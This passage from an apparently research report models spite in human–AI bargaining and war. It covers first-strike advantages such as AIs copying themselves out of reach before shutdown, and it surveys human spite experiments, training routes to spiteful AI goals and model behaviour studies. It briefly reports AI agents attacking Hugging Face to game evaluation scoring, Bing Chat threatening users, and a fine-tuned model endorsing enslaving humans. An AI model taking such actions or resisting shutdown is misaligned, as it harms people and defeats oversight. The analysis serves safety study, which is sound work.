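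A spiteful side demands a share of the prize larger than its chance of winning when its σ exceeds its own war cost divided by its rival's. Suppose the war cost is 0.3 for humans and 0.1 for AIs, and the odds are even. AIs with a σ of 0.5 would demand at least 0.533 of the prize, compared with 0.4 without spite. The more humans have to lose from a war, the less they would accept themselves and the more a spiteful AI would demand, so they have to offer it better terms.

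### When only one side is spiteful

If humans are selfish, σ₁σ₂ is zero, and there are always deals that both sides prefer to war, however spiteful the AIs are. As the AIs become more spiteful, the largest share humans can get from a deal falls towards what they would get from a war, and nearly all the savings from peace go to the AIs. The two sides will still make a deal as long as they know the odds, the costs and each other's spite, and can rely on the deal being kept.

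In the assurance game, by contrast, a σ above 0.5 in the AIs was enough to destroy the peace, because humans could only attack or hold back. When the two sides can bargain, humans can also compensate the AIs for the satisfaction they would give up by not fighting.

How much humans lose to the AIs' spite depends on who sets the terms. If the two sides meet in the middle of the range, selfish humans facing AIs with a σ of 0.5 get 0.467, instead of the 0.5 they would get if the AIs had no spite. If humans can make a single final offer, they get 0.533 instead of 0.6. If the AIs make the final offer, humans get 0.4 in either case, because even AIs without spite would offer them only the value of a war. Macé and colleagues see a related possible drawback of making AIs less spiteful, though they expect the effect to be small. An AI that shares human values might get worse deals from its competitors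 if they saw it as less willing to fight.

Lawsuits are a close parallel. Guha's *Malicious Litigation* models a plaintiff who gets some satisfaction from every dollar the defendant loses. A more malicious plaintiff is more likely to sue and receives more from a settlement. The parties still settle unless the defendant is malicious too. When both are malicious, settlement can fail even though neither has private information, and a sufficiently malicious defendant never settles.

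Settlement fails at a different point in Guha's model than in the one above, because her defendant enjoys only the plaintiff's legal costs and does not mind the plaintiff getting richer. For the same reason, higher legal costs for the plaintiff make failure more likely in her model, while in the model here higher costs widen the bargaining range as long as σ₁σ₂ is below 1. A modeller therefore has to decide whether a spiteful side resents everything its rival has or only enjoys the harm that fighting does.

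In *Malice in pretrial negotiations* (Guha, 2019), two parties bargain repeatedly before a trial. Each also enjoys keeping the other waiting. Some cases never settle, and the rest settle either immediately or just before the trial. Both parties know everything from the start, so the delays are not caused by hidden information, which is how economists usually explain them. Delay in talks between humans and AIs would therefore not show that either side was concealing its strength.

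### First strikes and overconfidence

A deal inside the range can fail if either side would gain by breaking it with a surprise attack. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back.

Suppose humans win with probability 0.55 if they strike first and 0.45 if the AIs do, a first-strike advantage of 10 percentage points, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. Selfish humans will keep the peace only if they get at least 0.55 − 0.1 = 0.45, and selfish AIs only if humans get no more than 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55. An equal split satisfies both. If both sides are spiteful, with σ = 0.5, humans need at least 0.517 and AIs will accept humans getting no more than 0.483. No division would then prevent an attack, though both sides would still prefer a reliable peace to war.

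In general, peace requires the first-strike advantage to be no larger than the width of the bargaining range. When war costs each side 0.1, the limits on this advantage are as follows.

| σ | Largest safe advantage if both sides are spiteful | Largest safe advantage if one side is spiteful |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 points | 20 points |
| 0.25 | 12 points | 16 points |
| 0.5 | 6.7 points | 13.3 points |
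| 0.75 | 2.9 points | 11.4 points |
| 1 | 0 points | 10 points |

An advantage of 10 points leads to war when both sides have a spite level σ above one third, or when one side's σ is above 1 and the other's is 0. One-sided spite can therefore lead to war even when neither side has private information.

Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. The European powers of 1914 strongly believed that attacking first gave an advantage, yet they had been at peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks the main effect of such advantages is to leave less room for error in bargaining. First-strike advantages may be larger between humans and AIs, if humans can switch a system off or a system can copy itself out of reach before the other side reacts. In the Salib–Goldstein table, an attacker gets 5000 against a passive rival. Each side would therefore need at least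 5000 of the 6000 being divided, so no division would secure peace even without spite.

Fearon's commitment problem arises when striking first improves the odds of winning. If striking first only reduces the attacker's losses from war, the bargaining range shrinks but does not close. Weapons that make total victory and total defeat more likely, and stalemate less likely, can even widen the range by making war more frightening.

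Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, find that a bargaining game has strategic complements, as in an arms race, when conflict does little harm and the first mover has a large advantage. Otherwise it has strategic substitutes, as in chicken. Since spite makes conflict feel less harmful, it might turn a rivalry in which firmness makes the other side yield into one in which firmness provokes an attack. They also find that the probability of conflict does not always fall as conflict becomes more harmful, so a narrower bargaining range need not raise the risk proportionally.

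Overconfidence shrinks the bargaining range, as a first-strike advantage does. If humans and AIs each believe they have a 55 percent chance of winning, their estimates add up to 110 percent, and the range shrinks by the extra 10 points. Some of the range remains without spite, but it disappears if both sides have a σ of 0.5. At that level of spite, the misjudgements Goldstein describes would need to be only a third as large as without spite to cause a war.

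Spite has much less effect on the danger from power shifts. Suppose there are two rounds, with a prize of 1 in each, and a war in the first round settles both. Humans have a 70 percent chance of winning now and will have a 30 percent chance in the second round, when the AIs can dictate terms. War now is worth 1.4 − 0.1 = 1.3 to selfish humans. Peace is worth at most 1.2, because the AIs can give up the whole first prize but will leave humans only 0.2 of the second, so the humans attack. If both sides have a σ of 0.5, the humans insist on a total of 1.367 and can get at most 1.267. The shortfall is 0.1 in both cases, because spite raises what the humans demand now and what they can hold out for later by the same amount.

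### A rival whose war costs are unknown

In practice, neither side will know exactly how much a war would hurt the other. Suppose humans make one final offer, their own war cost is 0.1, and they believe the AIs' cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.4. If humans demand *p* + *t*, selfish AIs accept when their war cost is at least *t* and fight otherwise, so the chance of war is *t*/0.4.

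A higher demand brings more if the AIs accept it, but it makes war more likely. For selfish humans the best balance is a *t* of 0.15, with a 37.5 percent chance of war. For humans with a spite weight of σ, it is

*t* = [0.4(1 + σ) − 0.1]/(2 + σ).

| Humans' σ | Demand at even odds | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.650 | 37.5% |
| 0.25 | 0.678 | 44.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.700 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.733 | 58.3% |

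Macé and colleagues attribute costly conflict to a trade-off between risk and reward under uncertainty. Spite makes the risk feel smaller and the reward larger. At a σ of 0.5, the tougher demand lowers the humans' average material payoff by only about 0.006, so they could adopt it and hardly notice the loss. It lowers the AIs' average material payoff by about 0.028.

Fearon shows that the side making the demand always runs some risk of war if its own cost of war is low enough. In this example, selfish humans take that risk only if war would cost them less than 0.4, whereas humans with a σ of 0.5 take it at any cost below 0.6.

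Spite in the side that receives the demand can get it better terms without making war more likely. If selfish humans know that the AIs have a σ of 0.5, they reduce their demand from 0.65 to 0.567. The AIs that refuse this demand have the same war costs as those that refused the higher one, so the chance of war stays at 37.5 percent. If the humans also have a σ of 0.5, they are less willing to lower their demand, because doing so enriches the AIs. The chance of war then rises to 58.3 percent, compared with 50 percent when only the humans are spiteful.

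### A rival whose spite is unknown

Humans may know the odds and the costs of war but not how much the AIs want them to lose. With even odds and war costs of 0.1, as before, selfish AIs would let humans have up to 0.6, but AIs with a σ of 1 would let them have only up to 0.5. Humans have to choose between demanding 0.5, which is safe, and demanding 0.6, which leads to war if the AIs are spiteful.

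If the probability of facing spiteful AIs is *r*, the risky demand is worth 0.6(1 − *r*) + 0.4*r* = 0.6 − 0.2*r* to selfish humans. This is more than the 0.5 they would get from the safe offer as long as *r* is below one half. At an *r* of 0.4, they gain an average of 0.02 by taking a 40 percent risk of war. They take this risk because an offer generous enough to keep the peace with spiteful AIs gives away too much when the AIs are probably not spiteful. The humans are neither mistaken about the AIs nor spiteful towards them.

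For any spite weight σ that the AIs might have, selfish humans choose the risky demand when *r* is below σ/(1 + σ). The threshold is one third for a σ of 0.5 and three quarters for a σ of 3. Humans must concede more to satisfy more spiteful AIs, so they are more willing to risk war on the chance that the AIs are not spiteful. Human spite raises the threshold further. If the AIs' σ might be 1, for example, a human spite weight of 0.5 raises it from one half to three quarters.

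The AIs could try to prevent such a war by telling humans how spiteful they are. But selfish AIs would also claim to be spiteful, because being believed would raise their share from 0.4 to 0.5. Fearon proves a similar result for a rival that privately knows how much war would hurt it. If the side making the demand does not choose its demand at random, an announcement that does not itself affect either side's payoff changes neither the demand nor the risk of war.

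AIs with a σ of 1 would not sacrifice anything of their own just to convince humans of their spite, because humans who recognised it would offer them exactly half, which such AIs value no more than a war. A sacrifice that also hurt humans could be worth it to them, so the most credible sign of spite would be an attack of some kind. This is a problem for the idea, also raised by Macé and colleagues, that training could favour spite in AIs because it wins concessions.

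### Spite that begins with an attack

A bargaining range calculated before a crisis can disappear during it if the first attack makes the victim vengeful. *Fairness preferences as a cause of inefficient war* (Lehmann, 2022) models a government that has suffered a terrorist attack. Its leader can fight or pay the attackers to stop. Some voters think paying would reward the attack, and they re-elect the leader only if there is a war. The others support whichever choice leaves the country richer.

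Let α be the share of voters who want retaliation. The leader values each option by multiplying the votes it would win by the income it would leave the country. If peace leaves the country with twice the income that war does, the leader fights when α is above two thirds. If peace leaves it with ten times as much, the threshold rises to just over 90 percent. Because votes and income are multiplied, peace is worth nothing to the leader if every voter wants retaliation, no matter how ruinous the war.

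Lehmann's model can apply even if neither the leader nor most of the leadership is spiteful. A human government could see the value of a deal with AIs and still reject it because the public wanted the AIs destroyed. A spiteful public can also prevent wars, because attackers have less reason to attack a country that they know will not make concessions. Lehmann concludes that the effect of spite on war depends on the context. The deterrent works only on AIs that anticipate human anger and want concessions. It would not stop an attack that started by accident, and it would make the resulting conflict harder to settle.

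### What the bargaining model assumes

The calculations assume that the two sides can divide the prize in any proportion. Suppose instead that an equal split is the only compromise available, and humans have a 58 percent chance of winning. With war costs of 0.1, selfish humans accept any share above 0.48, so they agree to the split. If both sides have a σ of 0.5, humans need at least 0.547, so they refuse. When only a few deals are possible, a narrow range of acceptable deals is less likely to include one of them.

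Fearon thinks truly indivisible stakes are rare, because opponents can add payments, link several issues or draw lots. Mafia families, for example, have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Powell (2006) treats indivisible stakes as another commitment problem, because even if both sides prefer a lottery to a war, the loser has to accept the result. This difficulty is acute for an off-switch, because an AI that lost the draw would have to let humans install it.

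The payoffs are also linear, so half the prize for certain is worth as much as an even chance of all of it. Fearon points out that most leaders probably prefer the certain half, and that this widens the range of deals both sides would accept. Spite could make them more cautious, because a defeat would mean losing the prize and also seeing the enemy enjoy it. If so, the range between spiteful sides that dislike risk is wider than the widths given here.

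Except in the cases of surprise attack and shifting power, the model assumes that both sides keep their agreements. Salib and Goldstein saw no court that could enforce a promise not to destroy the other side. Without one, the terms must always be good enough that neither side wants to break them. When σ is 0.5 on both sides, a first-strike advantage of seven points is already too large for any terms to meet this condition.

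## Estimating how spiteful people are towards rivals and machines

The spite weights in the examples so far were hypothetical, but economists estimate real ones by letting people pay to harm someone else. By the rule given earlier, a person who gives up *c* to make another person lose *h* must have a σ above *c*/*h*. This holds only if the person has no other motive, such as revenge or protection from an expected attack, and few experiments rule out all other motives.

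### Paying to destroy another person's money

Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, tested 116 people at Warwick University in groups of four. All four built up money by betting. The two whose surnames came first in the alphabet had more to bet with and received a gift worth £3. They then had about £11 on average, and the other two had about £6. Everyone could then anonymously destroy the others' money by paying between 0.02 and 0.25 units for each unit destroyed.

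Of these players, 62.5 percent destroyed some money, and the average player lost 48.7 percent of their earnings. Players were about as likely to destroy money at the highest price as at lower ones, although Zizzo and Oswald had expected that price to stop them. They did destroy less at the highest price, 525 units on average compared with 940.

Paying the highest price to destroy money suggests a σ above 0.25. But the rules raised negative final balances to zero, so players who expected to lose everything could destroy money for free, and doing so would show only that their σ was above zero. Few seem to have reasoned this way, since players who destroyed money were no more likely than others to have a negative balance before the adjustment.

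The experiment leaves room for several other motives:

- **Envy.** Richer players lost more, and most destroyers took at least as much from the richest player as from the next richest.
- **Desert.** For every extra unit that a victim owed to the favoured treatment, disadvantaged players destroyed an estimated 1.02 units more. For every extra unit won by betting, the figure was 0.65.
- **Expected retaliation.** Favoured players had the opposite pattern, perhaps because they expected an attack whatever they did. One wrote of the other players, "So I fried them first".
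- **Error.** Leaving out ten people who seemed confused hardly changed the share who destroyed money. Among the others, an additional spoken explanation lowered it from 67 to 58 percent, so misunderstanding may account for a few cases.

*Fear the evil eye* describes a version in which only one randomly chosen player's decision took effect. That player could not lose anything to the others, so no one had a reason to strike first. Almost half of the players still destroyed money, eliminating about 23 percent of the others' earnings.

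Abbink and Sadrieh (2008), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, tried to remove envy by giving both members of a pair the same expected income. Forty Dutch students earned money by rating magazine advertisements. After each round, they could destroy up to 80 cents of their partner's income at no cost to themselves. Students destroyed money in 8.5 percent of decisions when partners could see who was responsible, and in 39.4 percent when random losses helped to hide the damage. Fear of retaliation, not kindness, had apparently held them back when they could be identified. Because the destruction was free, these figures show that σ is above zero but not how far above. Some students may have destroyed money because they expected their partner to do the same.

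*The Moral Costs of Nastiness* (Abbink and Herrmann, 2009) reports a one-round version in which destroying money did have a cost. Significantly more people paid it when there was a chance that the other player's money would disappear anyway. A fixed spite weight σ predicts the opposite. If the money would disappear with probability *q*, paying to destroy it does only 1 − *q* times as much harm on average, so the σ needed to justify paying rises from *c*/*h* to *c*/[(1 − *q*)*h*] (own calculation). People seem to harm others more readily when they feel less responsible for the result.

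*Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) combined 95 studies with 24,086 participants from 38 countries. On average, people destroyed others' income in about 30 percent of cases. The share was 60 percent in vendetta games, where players take turns stealing from each other at a cost, and 14 percent in cooperation games where players could punish one another and retaliate. In the experiments closest to those of Zizzo and Oswald and of Abbink and Sadrieh, people destroyed income less often when doing so cost them money.

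### Refusing unfair offers

In the ultimatum game, a responder who refuses an offer of *y* out of a total of *T* gives up *y* and costs the proposer *T* − *y*. If spite were the only motive, refusal would imply

σ > *y*/(*T* − *y*).

The threshold is 0.11 for an offer of 10 percent of the total, 0.25 for 20 percent and 0.43 for 30 percent (own calculation). Zizzo and Oswald cite a high-stakes experiment in which responders still systematically refused offers below 30 percent in the final round. Taken at face value, this behaviour implies a σ of about 0.43.

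Responders also care how the proposer got the role, which a fixed σ cannot explain. In experiments that Zizzo and Oswald review, responders accepted more unequal splits from proposers who seemed to deserve the role. In one, proposers who had earned the role through a general-knowledge quiz offered significantly less than those chosen at random.

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) lists fairness, self-respect and a dislike of broken norms as reasons to reject an offer, and cites findings that sad or disgusted people reject offers more often. To study the influence of norms directly, *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) asks participants to rate how socially appropriate it is to reject each possible offer. Someone who rejects an offer because others would approve may not want the proposer to lose.

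People's behavior as proposers helps to separate spite from fairness. *Prejudice driven spite* (Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty, 2025), a theoretical paper, defines spiteful players as those who offer little but refuse low offers, and fair players as those who offer half and insist on half. Both refuse low offers, so an experiment that observes only responders cannot distinguish them.

### Bidding too much in auctions

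In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. *An Externality-Robust Auction* explains that a spiteful bidder therefore has a reason to bid too much, because a losing bid can raise the price the winner pays.

*Spite vs. risk* (Kirchkamp and Mill, 2019) compared spite and risk aversion as explanations for overbidding. Of its 244 participants at the University of Jena, 138 took part in a second-price all-pay auction, in which both bidders pay the lower of the two bids but only the higher bidder gets the prize. Risk-averse bidders should bid less than risk-neutral ones, whatever the prize is worth to them. Spiteful bidders should bid more, except when they value the prize very highly, when they should bid less.

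The bids followed the pattern that spite predicts. A model with spite fitted them significantly better than one without, with a best-fitting spite weight of 0.664. Adding risk aversion did not improve the fit. In the published version, Kirchkamp and Mill (2021) again find spite a convincing explanation for the bids.

The 0.664 estimate measures spite felt only by the loser, so it is not a σ. A side with a positive σ would also enjoy the loser's payment when it won. Equilibrium bids would be (1 + σ)/(1 − σ) times the selfish bid at every valuation, so spite would never lead to underbidding (own calculation). The participants, however, did underbid when they valued the prize highly.

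The same participants also made simpler choices that are easier to convert into values of σ. In one task, they could take 100 points and leave another person 85, or reduce both payoffs, to as little as 85 for themselves and 50 for the other person. Someone making the harshest choice gives up 15 points to take 35 from the other person, which requires a σ above 0.43. Envy can't explain this choice, since the person choosing is ahead either way. In two similar tasks, participants had to give up about 0.5 and 0.67 points for each point the other person lost.

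Only 12 percent of participants paid to reduce the other person's payoff in any of these tasks, or 18 percent including those who did so only when it was free. The nearly nine in ten who never paid behaved as if they had a σ below about 0.4 towards a stranger who had done nothing to them (own calculation). This is hard to reconcile with the figure from the auctions. That figure is based on the assumption that all bidders are equally spiteful and bid according to the equilibrium, so it may also reflect mistakes or other motives.

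Whether a person counts as spiteful also depends on the measure. Participants who were spiteful in the simple choices were only slightly more likely to raise a losing bid at the winner's expense (correlation of 0.137). Scores on a spitefulness questionnaire did not correlate significantly with either behaviour.

Karakostas and colleagues left second-price auctions out of their analysis because they found no clear way to separate spite from other causes of overbidding. Another leading explanation is that people believe a higher bid improves their chance of winning at little cost. Hörisch and Kirchkamp (2007), in *Less fighting than expected*, found systematic underbidding in wars of attrition, including second-price all-pay auctions. Auctions are therefore a weaker basis for estimating a spite weight than direct choices between payoffs.

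The table summarises what each measure implies about σ. The conversions are this report's own calculations and ignore other motives.

| Measure | Price per unit of harm | Result | Implied σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying money, Zizzo and Oswald | 0.02 to 0.25 | 62.5% of people | Above the price paid |
| Hidden destruction, Abbink and Sadrieh | 0 | 39.4% of decisions | Above 0 |
| Refusing 20% of the total | 0.25 | Depends on the experiment | Above 0.25 |
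| Costly simple choices, Kirchkamp and Mill | About 0.4 to 0.7 | 12% of people | Above about 0.4 |
| All-pay auction, Kirchkamp and Mill | Depends on the bids | Best-fitting weight 0.664 | No direct conversion |

### Bidding against people and machines

All these experiments measure behaviour towards other people. *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation* (Ferraz and Houf, 2026) studied how people compete against machines. It varied both the opponent and how the opponent was described, whereas most earlier studies of such competition varied only one of the two.

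They recruited 1,395 people in the United Kingdom and formed 1,033 pairs. In 362 pairs, both players were human. In the others, one person faced an AI agent trained either to imitate human bidding (336 pairs) or to play optimally (335 pairs). "Optimally" here means that the training gave more weight to decisions that had worked out well, not that the agent's strategy was the best possible.

Each pair played 30 rounds of a live auction for a prize of 100 points. Players raised the bidding in steps of 5, and both paid their own final bid, but only the higher bidder won the prize. Only the player who was behind could concede, and a round also ended if that player did nothing for ten seconds. A player who has bid 95 against a rival's 100 loses 95 points by conceding but only 5 by bidding 105 and winning, so both players have a reason to keep bidding beyond the value of the prize. In 14.2 percent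 of pairs, the average final price was above 100.

Before playing, some participants read only that they would face "an opponent". Others read that it was a human, an AI, an AI trained to imitate humans or an AI trained to play optimally, or that they had an even chance of facing either of two types. Every description was true. Because participants read different descriptions of the same type of opponent, Ferraz and Houf could estimate the effect of the description separately from the effect of the opponent's play.

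When participants faced a human described only as "an opponent", the median price was 56.2 points, where one point is 1 percent of the prize. The next table shows how the median price changed.

| Change | Effect on the median price | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Description names a human as certain or possible | +6.7 | 1.0 to 12.3 |
| Description names an optimising AI as certain or possible | −8.8 | −15.8 to −1.8 |
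| Description names "an AI" as certain or possible | −3.2 | Not significant |
| Description names an imitating AI as certain or possible | +0.3 | Not significant |
| Opponent is the imitating agent | −9.3 | −17.0 to −1.7 |
| Opponent is the optimising agent | −9.3 | −15.6 to −3.0 |

Bids do not measure spite directly, so they do not show that people are more spiteful towards humans than towards machines. A bid also gives the bidder a chance to win the prize, so it depends on greed and on how soon the bidder expects the rival to give up. People who expect an optimising machine to outplay them may bid less because they see no point in continuing. No participant faced a choice whose only benefit was the rival's loss, so the data do not show how much people would pay just to harm a rival, an amount from which σ could be estimated.

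The pattern of bids also fits poorly with spite. To a spiteful player who is behind, overtaking the rival is worth an extra 100σ points because it deprives the rival of the prize (own calculation). If the prospect of a human opponent made people more spiteful, they should have tried to overtake the rival more often when behind. In an exploratory analysis, Ferraz and Houf found no such change. Participants instead raised their own bids more often when they were already ahead, which increased what they would have to pay. The prospect of an optimising machine made such raises rarer. Ferraz and Houf suggest that a possible human rival may arouse a competitive motive, while pushing ahead against an optimising machine may seem futile. They say their data cannot settle the question.

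People do not seem to need to believe their rival is human for the effect to occur. After the final round, 61.4 percent of those who had read that their opponent was certainly human guessed it was an AI. But Ferraz and Houf asked only at the end, so these participants may have believed the description at first.

Both players finished with positive earnings in 14.9 percent of human pairs, compared with 5.1 percent of pairs with an AI agent. Some human pairs reached an unspoken truce, taking turns winning at low prices. The agents had little chance to learn this, because both players finished with positive earnings in only 28 of the 206 human pairs that provided their training data. The agents also could not adapt to the person they were playing, and never conceded when they were only one step behind. The difference therefore reflects how Ferraz and Houf built these agents, and does not show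 that people refuse to make truces with machines or that machines in general are worse at making them. Ferraz and Houf cite earlier research in which machines built to cooperate did so successfully with people.

The experiment has other limits. Ferraz and Houf assigned descriptions by session, so differences between sessions could have influenced the results. Participants also could not lose real money, so a player whose balance was far below zero could keep bidding to harm the rival at no real cost.

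### Harming a machine at a cost

A direct test of spite towards AI would let people pay to reduce a machine's payoff and compare their choices with those made about a person. The test would also need to establish that the machine had something to lose. A program in a laboratory usually has no use for money, so destroying its points harms nobody unless they belong to its owner. This leaves *h* in the ratio *c*/*h* either zero or unknown.

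Spite is also hard to interpret when an AI acts for someone. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* is about language models that play economic games on people's behalf. If a model makes an offer for a person in an ultimatum game and the responder refuses, that person loses the money. The responder could have refused out of anger at the model, its user or the offer itself.

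Ferraz and Houf report earlier findings that machines could sustain more cooperation than people, but only while people didn't know they were machines. In their own auction, however, the description "an AI" alone had no detectable effect. The two results are compatible if people expect less in return from a machine, or feel freer to take advantage of one, but don't particularly want to see it lose. People can cooperate less for either reason out of pure self-interest. The evidence doesn't justify assigning people a higher σ towards AIs than towards other people, and it is too indirect to justify a lower one.

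### From the laboratory to states and companies

The sums in these experiments were small. In Ferraz and Houf's auction, the prize in each round was worth 20 pence (own calculation). Ultimatum experiments with larger sums found similar patterns of refusal, so spiteful behaviour is not limited to trivial stakes. But no experiment can put a participant's survival or a country's economy at risk, and Levine warned against applying his spite weights to large stakes.

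The decision-makers also differ. Karakostas and colleagues found less destruction when others were watching, when procedures were fair and when people met repeatedly. A government that is watched by voters and courts and deals with the same AI company for years might therefore be more restrained than an anonymous student. But people were harsher towards outsiders in the money-destroying games, and destruction was more common in field experiments than in laboratories. These differences could make a laboratory estimate too high or too low.

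Laboratory results are more informative about the circumstances that bring out spite. People destroy more when they can hide their role, which suggests that a spiteful state or company would be more tempted to sabotage a rival's AI covertly than to attack it openly, because the victim would not know whom to punish. The high rate of destruction in vendetta games supports modelling much human spite as revenge.

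The finding that people also destroyed money they thought others had not earned is a reason for caution. If voters came to see the wealth of AI systems as undeserved, for instance because it came from work that people used to do, they might want to reduce it even if the systems had never attacked anyone. A government that depended on those voters could then act as if it had a positive σ at peace, which would give it another motive to strike first.

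The closest laboratory parallel to a state switching off a rival's AI is probably the first-strike game, which Karakostas and colleagues include in their analysis. Two players build up earnings over many rounds, and either can deactivate the other at any time. The deactivated player loses everything earned so far and earns less from then on, while the attacker gains no money. A player may still attack out of fear of being deactivated rather than out of spite. A state would have that motive too, and might also gain a market or a military advantage, so we could infer even less about its spite from its decision to attack.

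## Estimating how spiteful an AI might be

Many writers on AI risk expect a misaligned AI to have a spite weight of zero. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a system with almost any goal would try to gather resources and protect itself, because both would help it reach the goal. His example is a robot built only to play chess, which breaks into other machines and takes resources without regard for anyone's safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, argued in an essay that year that such an AI would neither hate people nor love them, but could use their atoms for something else.

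An indifferent AI harms people only as a means to something else or as a side effect. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated an attack by OpenAI agents on the software platform Hugging Face. In August 2026 it found a motive tied to the evaluation's scoring.

The case for expecting an AI to be indifferent rather than spiteful is that few conceivable goals refer to what others want and treat their loss as a gain, as a spiteful goal must. This argument would be strong if developers picked goals at random, but they train AI systems on human writing, on human judgements and sometimes in contests against rivals. Macé and colleagues describe four ways such training could give an AI a spiteful goal.

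### Four routes to a spiteful goal

Spite can be useful as a commitment. In the game of chicken described earlier, a side known to have a σ above 1/11 gets 5000 from a selfish opponent, because the opponent yields. Suppose developers trained a large population of selfish and spiteful programs on this game, let each program recognise whether its opponent was spiteful, and copied whichever kind scored better. Spiteful programs would spread until they made up about 90 percent of the population, when fights among them would cancel their advantage (own calculation). If programs could not recognise spite, being spiteful would bring no advantage, because it would not make opponents yield.

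Spite can also serve as a proxy for reward. If developers keep only the highest-scoring program in a group, a program can win by raising its own score or by lowering the others'. A program that valued its rivals' failure as an end in itself would do well in such training.

A third way an AI could become spiteful is by imitating people. People often retaliate when they gain nothing by it, and a system trained to copy them may learn a spiteful goal because that goal predicts their behaviour. Macé and colleagues add that human negotiators often overestimate how far one side's gain is the other's loss. Microsoft's Bing Chat may be an example of imitation. *A case for model persona research* describes how the chatbot briefly threatened its users, acted jealous of a user's wife and started fights about the date. Its training data contained many quarrels it could copy. But the chatbot gave up nothing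 by making these threats, so they are no evidence that it would have given anything up to carry them out.

Finally, a system can generalise badly from training that never rewarded spite. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma from earlier, each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Attacking a peaceful rival brings an immediate gain of 2000, but two rounds of retaliation would lower the attacker's discounted payoff by 3420, which is enough to deter it. A program that retaliates forever gets the same training score as one that stops after two rounds, because nobody attacks either of them (own calculation). Training therefore does nothing to discourage the harsher rule, which may also be simpler to learn.

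*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) reports that after GPT-4o was trained to write insecure code, it sometimes said in unrelated conversations that AI should enslave humans. The model may have become hostile, or it may have learned to play a villain.

The four routes may produce different kinds of spite. Training on contests could produce a general wish to see others lose, while training on punishment is more likely to produce vengefulness. Competition between teams could produce hostility towards one group. An AI that had learned to harm competing programs might never try to harm people.

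It is also uncertain whether a motive learned in training would last. Macé and colleagues consider two possibilities, without claiming to know which is right. Motives that a system picks up early may become a permanent goal, so that a brief period of competitive training could have a lasting effect. Alternatively, the result may depend only on the training objective and on what neural networks learn easily, in which case spite would last only if one of these favoured it.

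### How selection on relative score rewards harm

In 1988 the economist Mark Schaffer showed that selection in a small population can favour harming rivals. Suppose *N* programs play one another and developers copy those that score better than the rest. A program can give up *c* points to make one rival lose *h*. This lowers the average score of the other *N* − 1 programs by *h*/(*N* − 1), so the program improves its relative position if

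*c*/*h* < 1/(*N* − 1).

Selection therefore favours the same acts as a spite weight of 1/(*N* − 1), which is also the stable weight in Leininger's contests. In the chicken game, a program that fights back loses 500 points and its attacker loses 5500. In a population of eleven, the other ten programs lose an average of 550, so the program that fights back gains 50 points relative to them. In a population of twelve, the other eleven lose an average of 500, so it gains nothing relative to them (own calculation).

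Large populations do not always remove this pressure. An act that harms every rival at once, such as corrupting a resource they all need, lowers their average score by the full *h*, so it improves a program's score relative to that average whenever *c* is less than *h*. The pressure also remains if developers keep only the top scorer and two programs are far ahead of the others. Each of the two then has the same incentive to harm the other as if its σ were 1, however many programs there are (own calculation).

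Karev describes a model by Morgan and Steiglitz (2003) that expresses the same idea with a payoff matrix, G − βGᵀ. G lists a player's own payoffs for each pair of choices. Its transpose, Gᵀ, swaps the rows and columns, so it lists the opponent's payoffs. The degree of spite, β, runs from 0 to 1 and has the same role as σ, so each entry in G − βGᵀ is a felt payoff.

In standard evolutionary models, a strategy spreads if it earns more than the population average, and spite cannot evolve. Morgan and Steiglitz instead let a strategy spread when it earns more than the opponents it meets, which corresponds to a β of 1.

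Hilbe (2011), also described by Karev, studies an infinite population whose members interact and reproduce in random groups of *N*. His matrix, G − (G + Gᵀ)/*N*, is a rescaled version of G − Gᵀ/(*N* − 1), so the effective spite weight is again 1/(*N* − 1) (own calculation). The pressure towards spite therefore depends on the size of the group in which programs compete, so a developer who trained a million programs but let them compete only in pairs would create as much of it as one who trained two.

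Even so, spite does not always win. Karev let populations with different values of β compete. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the population without spite took over. In another game that he classes as a prisoner's dilemma, no value of β took over.

### How closely language-model training resembles this

Most training of language models lacks the conditions for this kind of selection. In the first stage, a model learns to predict the next word of a text and has no rival. Later stages often use relative scores, but relative scoring favours harm only when competitors can affect one another. In group relative policy optimisation, a common method that DeepSeek introduced in 2024, a model writes several answers to one question, and each answer's reward depends on how its score compares with the group average. The model writes each answer separately, so no answer can interfere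 with another.

Self-play comes closer. *SPIRAL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025), for example, trained language models on zero-sum games, such as a simplified form of poker, played against copies of themselves. As shown earlier, spite does not change which choices are best when the material payoffs are zero-sum, so a model that wants to win and a model that wants its opponent to lose earn the same reward. Macé and colleagues worry that many such games could produce a general preference for others' losses. Because the reward alone doesn't favour this preference over a desire to win, the result would depend on which of the two the network learns more easily.

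Reinforcement learning with several agents could make an AI more or less spiteful. Agents that share a reward have a reason to help one another, but those competing for a ranking in a shared environment can gain from sabotage. Developers publish few details of their training environments, so outsiders cannot tell how common either arrangement is.

### Paying to lower another model's score

Researchers can also estimate a spite weight from what models do. *neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues, 2025) gave eight language models a choice of four ways to allocate points to themselves and another model. Each model chose first without knowing its standing, again after being told it was ahead or behind, and a third time after being told what the other model had supposedly done. The study produced 896 of these conversations for each payoff table. One payoff table offered the options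 below. The last column shows how many points a model gives up, compared with the option in the row above, for each further point the other model loses (own calculation).

| Option | Model's points | Other model's points | Price per unit of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | – |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0.17 |
| C | 2 | −2 | 0.67 |
| D | −1 | −6 | 0.75 |

Option D is the best choice only for a model with a σ above 0.75. Llama 4 Maverick moved towards options that penalised the other model heavily, even when this left it worse off. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 kept choosing option B, which at face value implies a σ between 0.17 and 0.67.

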